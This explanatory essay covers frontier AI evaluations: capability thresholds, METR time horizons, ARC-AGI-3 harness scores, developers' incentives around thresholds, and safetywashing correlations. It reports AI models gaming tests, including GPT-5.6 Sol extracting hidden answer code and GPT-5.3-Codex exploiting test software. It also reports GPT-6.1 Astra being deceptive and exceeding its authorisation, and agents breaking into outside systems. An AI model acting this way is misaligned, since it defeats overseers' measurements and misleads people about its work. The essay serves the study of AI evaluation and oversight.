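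OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that by 1 September the company had come to believe that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also directed it at a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

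This evidence is much more direct than a score on a simulated network, because the software was real and the flaws were new. OpenAI still had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system, along with the benchmark results, amounted to success against "many" critical systems. *Path to Astra* gives no failure rate for the expert-led attempts, but if OpenAI judged wrongly, it erred on the side of caution.

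OpenAI released the model even though it had reached Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company launched it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after strengthening its protections against misuse. The threshold determined which safeguards OpenAI needed, and the company then judged separately that they were good enough.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. According to its transparency pages, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse and also treated it as having CB-1 capabilities.

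In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Someone who saw only that the model hadn't reached CB-2 would miss both qualifications.

The wording of the threshold has changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks company documents, reports that the earlier description focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the newer one focuses on whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. The newer wording is easier to apply but seems to describe a higher level of ability, so findings that a model falls below the threshold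 are hard to compare across the two versions.

Anthropic has also made single pass marks less important. The 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) puts more weight on overall assessments of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the tests of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low depended partly on judgement.

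### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR's time-horizon suite shows how a test can lose its ability to rule out a capability. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it well, testers need tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was short enough to support METR's conclusion that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones.

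Models then caught up with the longest tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Even if a model completed all five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be as low as 55%, assuming the five were independent samples of such work. The testers also couldn't tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model began to fail.

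Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. For example, in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, and got three incompatible results depending on how it scored the runs that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
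|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

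The right way to score a shortcut depends on the threat being tested. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's test software in two network scenarios. OpenAI regarded this as realistic attacking skill, but it still fixed the faults and retested the model. In METR's suite, a model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do days of software work. But counting every attempt to cheat as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

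METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be correct, but this evidence is weaker than a test the model clearly failed would be. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR said this hadn't changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

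AISI has nearly reached the same limit. The longest task in its shorter cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The cap keeps the trend measurable, but it means the figures can't be used as an upper bound on what an attacker could do.

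### When a report doesn't connect scores to its conclusion

Critics of company safety reports complain that developers publish high scores next to a reassuring conclusion without explaining how they reached that conclusion from the scores, or what result would have changed their minds. One of their examples is OpenAI's 2025 model o3, which matched or beat the expert baseline on several biology tests. OpenAI placed it just below its High threshold without explaining how it differed from a model that would cross that threshold.

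The report on GPT-5.3-Codex is better here because OpenAI names the necessary skills, links each to a test and lists the limits of every test. But one important step is still hard to check. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it wasn't consistent enough. The two models scored 87% and 90% on OpenAI's consistency test, and OpenAI's discussion of these results doesn't state the pass mark. Each model made about 102 attempts, so the gap is roughly three attempts and could easily be luck. If the pass mark fell between the two scores, chance may have decided which model passed.

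Developers have reasons to rely on judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership consider other evidence alongside the scores, and the company keeps some details of its safeguards private because they might help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum says there is no agreed method for turning even the most realistic simulations into estimates of risk. A fixed pass mark could therefore give a false impression of precision.

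These are good reasons not to let a single score decide everything, but less convincing reasons for leaving out the pass marks that a developer did use. The Forum notes that assessment reports may explain how developers chose their thresholds and why a given score does or doesn't mean that a bottleneck has been removed. A developer could publish that much without telling an attacker anything useful, and outsiders could then check how far above or below the pass mark a model had scored.

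## How one test comes to serve both uses

People can start using a test differently without changing any of its tasks. Researchers may publish a test to warn the public about AI progress, and developers may then compete to pass it. When a high score triggers expensive safeguards, a developer may instead benefit from a low one. There is plenty of evidence that developers compete on tests meant as warnings, but much less that they deliberately keep scores low.

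### ARC-AGI, from measure to target

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, so he gave every puzzle its own rule.

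The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the goal is to measure the gap between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The foundation wants each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). When the third version appeared in March 2026, Semafor reported Chollet's view that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI (*AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*).

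A test like this makes an attractive target because it is public and unsolved, and anyone who tries a puzzle can see that a machine ought to manage it. The foundation also encouraged competition. A 2020 contest with $20,000 in prizes drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, dates the rapid progress to 2024, when a new contest offered $600,000 for passing 85% and more than 1,430 teams took part. The best score that year was 55.5%. Prize money probably helped, but methods were also improving quickly.

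The foundation believes that developers later trained leading models on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether or not they meant to target the test. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from its correct reasoning, then repeat the process millions of times. Hiding the test puzzles offers little protection if they closely resemble the public ones. As evidence of such training, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning used ARC's code for turning numbers into colours although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This strongly suggests that the model's training data included ARC data, but it does not show how much that raised the model's score.

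### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, and it deliberately made the private ones harder and different in kind. A model's score on a level it completes depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

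A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. At launch, the best model scored 0.5%.

The foundation originally refused to use a harness for official scores because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. A harness from Duke University had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

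OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) questioned the official setup, explaining that it deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, as it does in ChatGPT, the score on the public games nearly tripled.

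In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the memory features the developer built for the model.

| Model | Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Public | 38.3% |
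| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | Semi-private | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost $26,000. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

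Astra should be compared with its predecessor using scores from the same setup, which show a large improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people instead compared 7.8% with 99.9%, Astra's score in a different setup. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage.

A decision-maker with a threshold needs the Provider Adapter score. Suppose a government had promised to act when any available system reached 80%. Astra would fall below that mark on the Standard harness, but any customer could build a system above it, because the Provider Adapter relies on documented features that OpenAI sells. The Standard harness gives the fairest comparison between models, but it would understate what people could do with Astra.

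Even a score of 99.9% needs interpretation before anyone acts on it. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of ten testers completed each one. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games, so "human level" could mean very different pass marks. A mid-range score is also ambiguous, because a model could get 62.7% either by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people or by matching people on most levels and failing the hardest.

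ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. This position is reasonable, but it makes ARC-AGI-3 a weak alarm, and nobody had promised to do anything at a particular score. OpenAI used the result in its launch post, quoting ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt on Astra "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

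### Benchmarks as failing unit tests

Some benchmarks are targets from the start. Programmers often write a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of a program, before they write the piece itself. The test fails at first, and they work on the code until it passes. One proposal is to design AI benchmarks the same way, by choosing a skill that people have and models lack, such as learning from experience or knowing what one doesn't know, and publishing a test of it that the best models fail badly. Developers would then work on missing skills instead of gaining another point on tests that models have nearly mastered.

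A benchmark built this way resembles the milestone challenges of game-playing research. Like a threshold test, it has a definite point at which the answer changes, but its designers hope models will reach that point.

Passing the test can still mean less than its designers intended. A finite set of tasks can't show that a system has an ability as broad as learning from experience, as Raji and colleagues argued about general benchmarks.

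### Whether capability benchmarks help safety

If a hard public test directs developers' effort, people who worry about advanced AI have a reason not to publish one. People who work on AI safety disagree about this, especially about tests of programming and AI research.

The best argument for building such tests is that setting a rule for an ability requires a way to measure it. Many officials would want to regulate AI if they expected it to be very powerful soon, but they doubt that it will be. A law that takes effect only when models reach a stated result could win support from both believers and sceptics. Forecasters could also predict results on the test and build a record that others can check. Supporters add that the large companies already have internal tests, so a public one mostly informs everybody else.

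Opponents reply that researchers have improved AI systems for more than a decade mainly by optimising benchmark scores. A good test of a model's ability to do AI research shows a company which of its experiments improved that ability. That benefit is certain and immediate, while the benefit to policy depends on an official noticing the result and acting on it. On this view, a safety researcher who builds the test helps the people they hoped to slow down.

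There is less disagreement about tests of misuse. Companies have little commercial reason to make a model better at designing weapons, so few people expect them to compete on such a test, and keeping the tasks private further reduces the risk that they will. Automated AI research is the hardest case, because the ability is valuable to developers and also matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to restrict those developers.

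Two kinds of evidence would help settle this. Researchers could measure the downside of publishing a benchmark by tracking pairs of similar abilities, publishing a benchmark for only one of each pair, and checking with hidden tasks whether models then improve faster at that ability. They could measure the benefit by asking officials and companies in advance which result would change their minds, then checking whether they did change their minds when that result came in.

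The evidence is thin. ARC-AGI-1 was public for about five years before scores rose quickly, so publishing a target isn't always enough to speed up progress. Anthropic (2026) had hoped that its capability thresholds would create wider agreement about AI risks, but reports that this mostly didn't happen. It does think its policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar ones and helped to inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. The policy as a whole influenced those decisions, rather than any particular test result.

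### When a lower score pays

OpenAI found the faults in the ARC-AGI-3 setup because a low score puzzled it, and a company that wants a higher score has a strong reason to keep looking for faults. If the games had measured an ability that triggered expensive safeguards, OpenAI would have welcomed the same low score, and perhaps nobody would have checked the setup.

Suppose each point on a test is worth $1 million to a developer in sales and reputation, and a score of 60 or more triggers safeguards that cost $20 million.

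| Reported score | Value with a ranking only | Value with safeguards at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | $59 million | $59 million |
| 70 | $70 million | $50 million |
| 80 | $80 million | $60 million |

In a ranking, a developer always gains from a higher score. With the threshold, a developer whose model could score 70 is $9 million better off reporting 59, and crossing the threshold pays only if the model can score more than 79. If points on the test have no commercial value, as with many tests of dangerous abilities, crossing never pays.

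The developer also has to consider what happens if people find out. Let m be the score that full testing would reveal, t the highest score that avoids the safeguards, b the value of a point and C the cost of the safeguards. If p is the chance of exposure and L is the loss it would bring, staying below the line pays when

C > b(m − t) + pL

In the example, C is 20 and b(m − t) is 11, so the expected cost of exposure must be at least $9 million to remove the advantage. A 20% chance of losing $45 million meets this minimum.

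This argument assumes that a developer cares only about money. Real developers may also want to avoid causing harm, and the people who run the tests may not share the sales department's interests. The argument predicts that developers under this pressure will test less thoroughly, interpret borderline results generously, or change the threshold or what it requires.

The evidence of less thorough testing is weak. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low. The omission fits the prediction, but carelessness could also explain it, and a company trying to hide an ability would be unlikely to disclose the omission.

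Companies have interpreted borderline results in different ways. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, but it also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which addressed some of the same dangers. In other borderline cases, including OpenAI's High designation for GPT-5.3-Codex, companies applied the stricter safeguards without proof that a model needed them.

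Changes to the rules are the easiest to document. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The amendment, which Anthropic described as minor, left the threshold unchanged but made its requirements easier to meet. Anthropic made much larger changes to the rules nine months later.

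### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

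*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the policy institute GovAI, compares the two versions. The old policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower was full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, and if a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy keeps only a higher threshold, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. The old policy also committed Anthropic to protecting more capable models against theft by state-level attackers, while the new one makes this a recommendation to the whole industry.

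Anthropic removed the lower threshold two weeks after saying that it was struggling to rule that threshold out, which fits the payoff argument. According to Williams and Freund, the company justified the rewrite partly on the grounds that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. This justification is the most direct evidence of the pressure, though it doesn't show that Anthropic gave in to it.

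Anthropic's main explanation is that a single company can't meet the stricter requirements alone. If it paused while its competitors carried on, it would fall behind, and less careful developers might take the lead. Anthropic also found that test results fell into a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory study was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

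Both explanations could be true. A model that weighs the benefits of a pause against its drawbacks can't distinguish between them, because losing ground to competitors is a large part of the drawbacks. Some details support Anthropic's account. It kept its existing safeguards, and it says it chose not to quietly define future ones so that they were easy to meet. It also lost some people's trust by openly withdrawing the commitment. But Anthropic could have kept the lower research threshold as a trigger for publishing its evidence, even if it no longer wanted to promise a pause.

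Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow, and they point out that the old policy already had an escape clause for cases where competitors were less careful. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months with its reasons for continuing. They worry most that other companies will weaken their own promises and that Anthropic still mostly judges itself.

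Less now happens at a threshold, so Anthropic has less reason to avoid declaring that a model has reached one. If the incentive to avoid declarations was distorting its judgement before, Anthropic should now be more willing to make them, though each one would also change less.

### OpenAI's shelved model

The payoff argument fits the case of GPT-6.1 Astra less well. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's testing and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. OpenAI cancelled the release the day before its annual developer conference.

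This was an expensive response to the company's own tests, and OpenAI could have called the results borderline. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't name. It had also improved in a way customers would notice. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

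The case shows that a developer will sometimes accept a large loss because of an internal result, but it isn't a clean test of the prediction. Customers don't want a coding assistant that misreports its work, so safety and sales partly favored the same decision. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian health database, so another incident would have been unusually damaging. And because it hadn't published a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether it followed a rule set in advance or made a new decision under pressure. A better test would be a model that customers badly want, that behaves well, and that only just reaches a dangerous ability.

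### Outside evaluators, private tasks and prior commitments

Each of the usual remedies changes a different part of the developer's calculation. Outside evaluators make a developer that tests weakly more likely to be exposed, because they may get a higher score than it reported. To do so, they need enough access and computing power to elicit the model's best performance themselves. An evaluator who only reads the developer's report can check its reasoning but may never learn what the developer didn't try.

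Anthropic's policy shows how limited such review can be. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the report. Anthropic says well-established organisations for broader review don't yet exist. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This makes review less dependent on management, though the Trust still has to use the power.

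Keeping tasks private guards against inflated scores better than against artificially low ones, because a developer can still get a low score on hidden tasks by giving the model poor tools or little time. Private tasks are therefore most useful for threshold decisions when an outside evaluator also controls the testing conditions.

A specific commitment made before a test makes it more embarrassing for a developer to reinterpret the result. Before testing a model, the developer could publish the pass mark, the number of attempts, the tools and the name of the person who will decide. These promises are easy to keep, so the developer has less reason to abandon them than a promise to pause for years. Publishing these details would also have helped outsiders judge the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

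Commitments to expensive safeguards are more fragile because the company that makes them can also change them, as Anthropic did. A rule that binds every major developer removes much of this problem. Competitors would have to adopt the same safeguards at the same threshold, so a developer that declared a dangerous ability would lose less ground to them. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for such rules. The safeguards would still cost money, which would give companies a reason to report low scores, so a common rule would also need outside testing.

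## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety or general capability

Safety benchmarks are meant to measure properties such as honesty and resistance to misuse. Scoring well on them could win a developer customers, whereas a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can cost it money. Some people who want safer AI therefore want developers to compete on safety benchmarks, in the hope that competition can improve these properties as it improved image recognition.

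### The case for competing on safety

Supporters expect safety benchmarks to show which methods work, so that funders can direct money to those methods. Shared benchmarks would also help researchers who have never worked on safety, in China as well as the West, to publish and build careers in the field. Auditors and regulators could use the same tests.

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* advises people who want to popularise a new subfield to start by defining its metrics. It recommends choosing a task that current systems do badly, reporting a single number, and including a few thousand test items so that a 1% improvement is visible. It also recommends publishing a simple method and a better one to show that progress is possible. This advice describes how to build a hill-climbing benchmark, and the guide warns that researchers may game it.

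Rinehart's *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) argues that the market already rewards safety, because the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better tools for aligning them. That is plausible for faults that customers notice. *Don't Rely on a Race to the Top*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more sceptical. It notes that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and argues that competition needs regulation to set a minimum standard.

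Competition on a safety benchmark helps only if raising the score requires making models safer. If more capable models automatically score higher, developers can continue their existing work and advertise the higher scores as safety improvements.

### Comparing safety scores with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing", meaning that someone presents a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, measures how closely safety scores follow capability. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, also helped write the guide to designing metrics. The method has four steps:

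1. Collect many models' scores on a set of capability benchmarks. The researchers used 12, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They tested 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.
2. Rescale the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because of its units.
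3. Reduce each model's 12 scores to one. Principal component analysis finds the weights that make the weighted total vary as much as possible between models, and that total is the model's capability score.
4. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher numbers meaning safer, and compare the two rankings.

If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and vⱼ is that benchmark's weight, then

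capability score of model i = Σⱼ vⱼ zᵢⱼ

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' capability scores and 78% in the base models', so it was a reasonable summary. For the last step, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and the researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low.

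### Which safety scores rose with capability

These are the results for chat models:

| Safety area | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.79; 0.62 |
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Supervising AI on work people can't fully check | GPQA; QuALITY | 0.78; 0.89 |
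| Coping with altered or deliberately hard text | ANLI; AdvGLUE | 0.82; 0.66 |
| Stating confidence accurately | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Avoiding bias | CrowS-Pairs; Discrim-Eval; BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.29; 0.33; −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
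| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The correlations with training compute were generally similar, so a developer could raise many of these scores just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

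The choice of metric could matter as much as the safety area. One way to score how well a model judges its own confidence is the Brier score, an average squared error. If a model is right a fraction a of the time and always claims confidence c in its answer, its expected squared error is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that gives every answer 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time gets a better score, 0.06, although it is underconfident. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. RMS calibration error, which leaves out the second term, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

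### Four models in the same order

Suppose four developers each release a model, and only developer C has done any safety work.

| Model | Capability score | Safety score | Rank on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 2 |
| C | 55 | 66 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 4 |

The rankings are identical, so ρ is 1. Anyone who knew the capability ranking could have predicted the safety ranking without running the safety test. Developer A can advertise its model as the safest even though A did nothing to improve safety, and developer C gets no credit.

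The benchmark also gives C little reason to continue. For the other three models, 15 more points of capability come with 10 more points of safety. C could therefore overtake B on safety by making its model more capable, which would also attract customers.

The scores contain a little more information than the ranks. A, B and D lie on a straight line that predicts a safety score of 60 for C, which actually scored 66. That gap is weak evidence of safety work, though with so few models it could also be luck. Testing C before and after its safety training would provide better evidence.

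If C overtook B, each would move by one rank and ρ would fall to 0.8, which is about the correlation for TruthfulQA. So even when the correlation is "high", one developer can do somewhat better on safety than its model's capability predicts.

### Results from newer models

The chat models that Ren and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and the leading models have changed a lot since then. Two studies from 2026 cover related questions with newer models, but neither repeats the original procedure exactly.

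In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They then excluded eight because of saturation or formatting problems. If the groups reflect what the benchmarks measure, benchmarks in the same group should rank models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups.

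For ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the safety rankings correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. The study's findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. This supports the 2024 result for several areas and makes it less likely that the overlap was limited to older models.

BBQ is one of the most widely used bias tests, and often the only one whose results companies report when they release a model. It includes questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, after a passage that says only that they often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased, or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

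The correlation between two safety benchmarks for refusal, or two for bias, was also often close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore rank high on one test and low on another that was supposed to measure the same thing. The researchers don't conclude that the tests are badly made, since a concept like bias may have several parts that don't rise together. But a customer can't tell from a score labelled simply "bias" which part has improved.

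Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests of AI agents, models that use tools and take actions. They started with up to 22 models from 2024–25 and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. More capable models tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. This correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks went from 0.08 to 0.34, whereas the 2024 study had found negative values. The two studies used different attacks as well as different models, so newer models may not explain the difference.

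Among models with similar capability scores, safety also varied by developer. After adjusting for capability, the developer's identity accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking results and more than half in the jailbreak results. Only seven organisations had enough models for this comparison, and it can't show what caused the differences. Still, a benchmark needs to measure such differences between developers if it is to reward safety work.

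### What a high correlation leaves open

A test's results can correlate highly with a trait the test doesn't measure. Children's weights are closely correlated with their heights because both increase as they grow, but scales measure only weight. Ren and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that a high correlation with general capability indicates that a benchmark is probably measuring capability.

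Capability may also produce the property that a safety benchmark measures. A model can't avoid a common misconception about medicine unless it knows the facts, and a patient is better off with the correct answer whether it came from safety research or a larger training run. Ren and colleagues accept that such a property can be worth having, but they advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. This is sensible advice for choosing research problems, but someone deciding whether to use a model today still needs to know how often it gives false answers.

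A third possibility is that the developers that can afford the largest models also spend the most on safety training. Safety and capability would then rise together even if the safety training caused the improvement in safety. Comparing finished models can't rule this out.

The claim that half of safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions, which its creators hoped would help researchers study how people could get reliable answers from systems that know more than they do. A model's own score on GPQA was always likely to rise with its capability. The correlation is a good reason not to advertise that score as a measure of safety, but it is weak evidence about whether experiments with people are useful.

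### What a low correlation leaves open

A benchmark that gave models random scores would have an average correlation of zero with capability. Noise pulls real correlations towards zero too. If a safety property truly correlates with capability at 0.8, but only a quarter of the variation in its scores is real, the expected correlation is about

0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4

This would put it right at the cut-off for "low".

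With 26 independent models, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.39 in either direction. The 95% interval for Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.64, so its true correlation might be as high as Chatbot Arena's. The real uncertainty is probably larger because eight of the 26 models came from the same Qwen family.

Wang and colleagues show that correlations between safety scores can be misleading when they come from only a few models. Two safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. When they repeatedly drew seven of those 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

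A measure can also appear independent of capability because it ignores part of the task. R-Judge asks a model to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its usual metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76. Specificity, the share of safe records the model labels correctly, correlated at only 0.16, but it is a poor measure of safety on its own because a model that labelled every record safe would get a perfect score.

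F1 has the opposite weakness. R-Judge labels 52.7% of its records unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

which beats five of the 21 real models that gave valid answers. An average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records would give either fixed answer only 0.5.

A strongly negative correlation with capability also needs careful interpretation. More capable models usually get worse scores on WMDP, so Ren and colleagues are right to consider it safe from safetywashing. But capability still predicts the ranking of models on WMDP at least as well as it predicts their ranking on TruthfulQA, so the model that scores as safest may simply be the one that knows least.

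### Reporting the correlation

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They also want designers to look for safety properties that aren't correlated with capability, and developers to claim that safety has improved only when it has improved faster than capability.

*Safetywashing* questions whether instructions for using a benchmark properly would be enough to prevent misuse. BBQ's creators included questions that give enough information to be answered, as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Accuracy on these clear questions had a 0.77 correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result. Companies may want to look responsible, and researchers may want grants for safety work, so both have reasons to ignore such instructions.

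One objection is that the correlation depends on which models are tested. For R-Judge's specificity, it fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. Researchers should therefore publish the correlation with its margin of error and the list of models, and update it as models change. Testing enough models is expensive, but Desai and colleagues have released their data so that designers of new benchmarks can compare their results with existing ones at lower cost.

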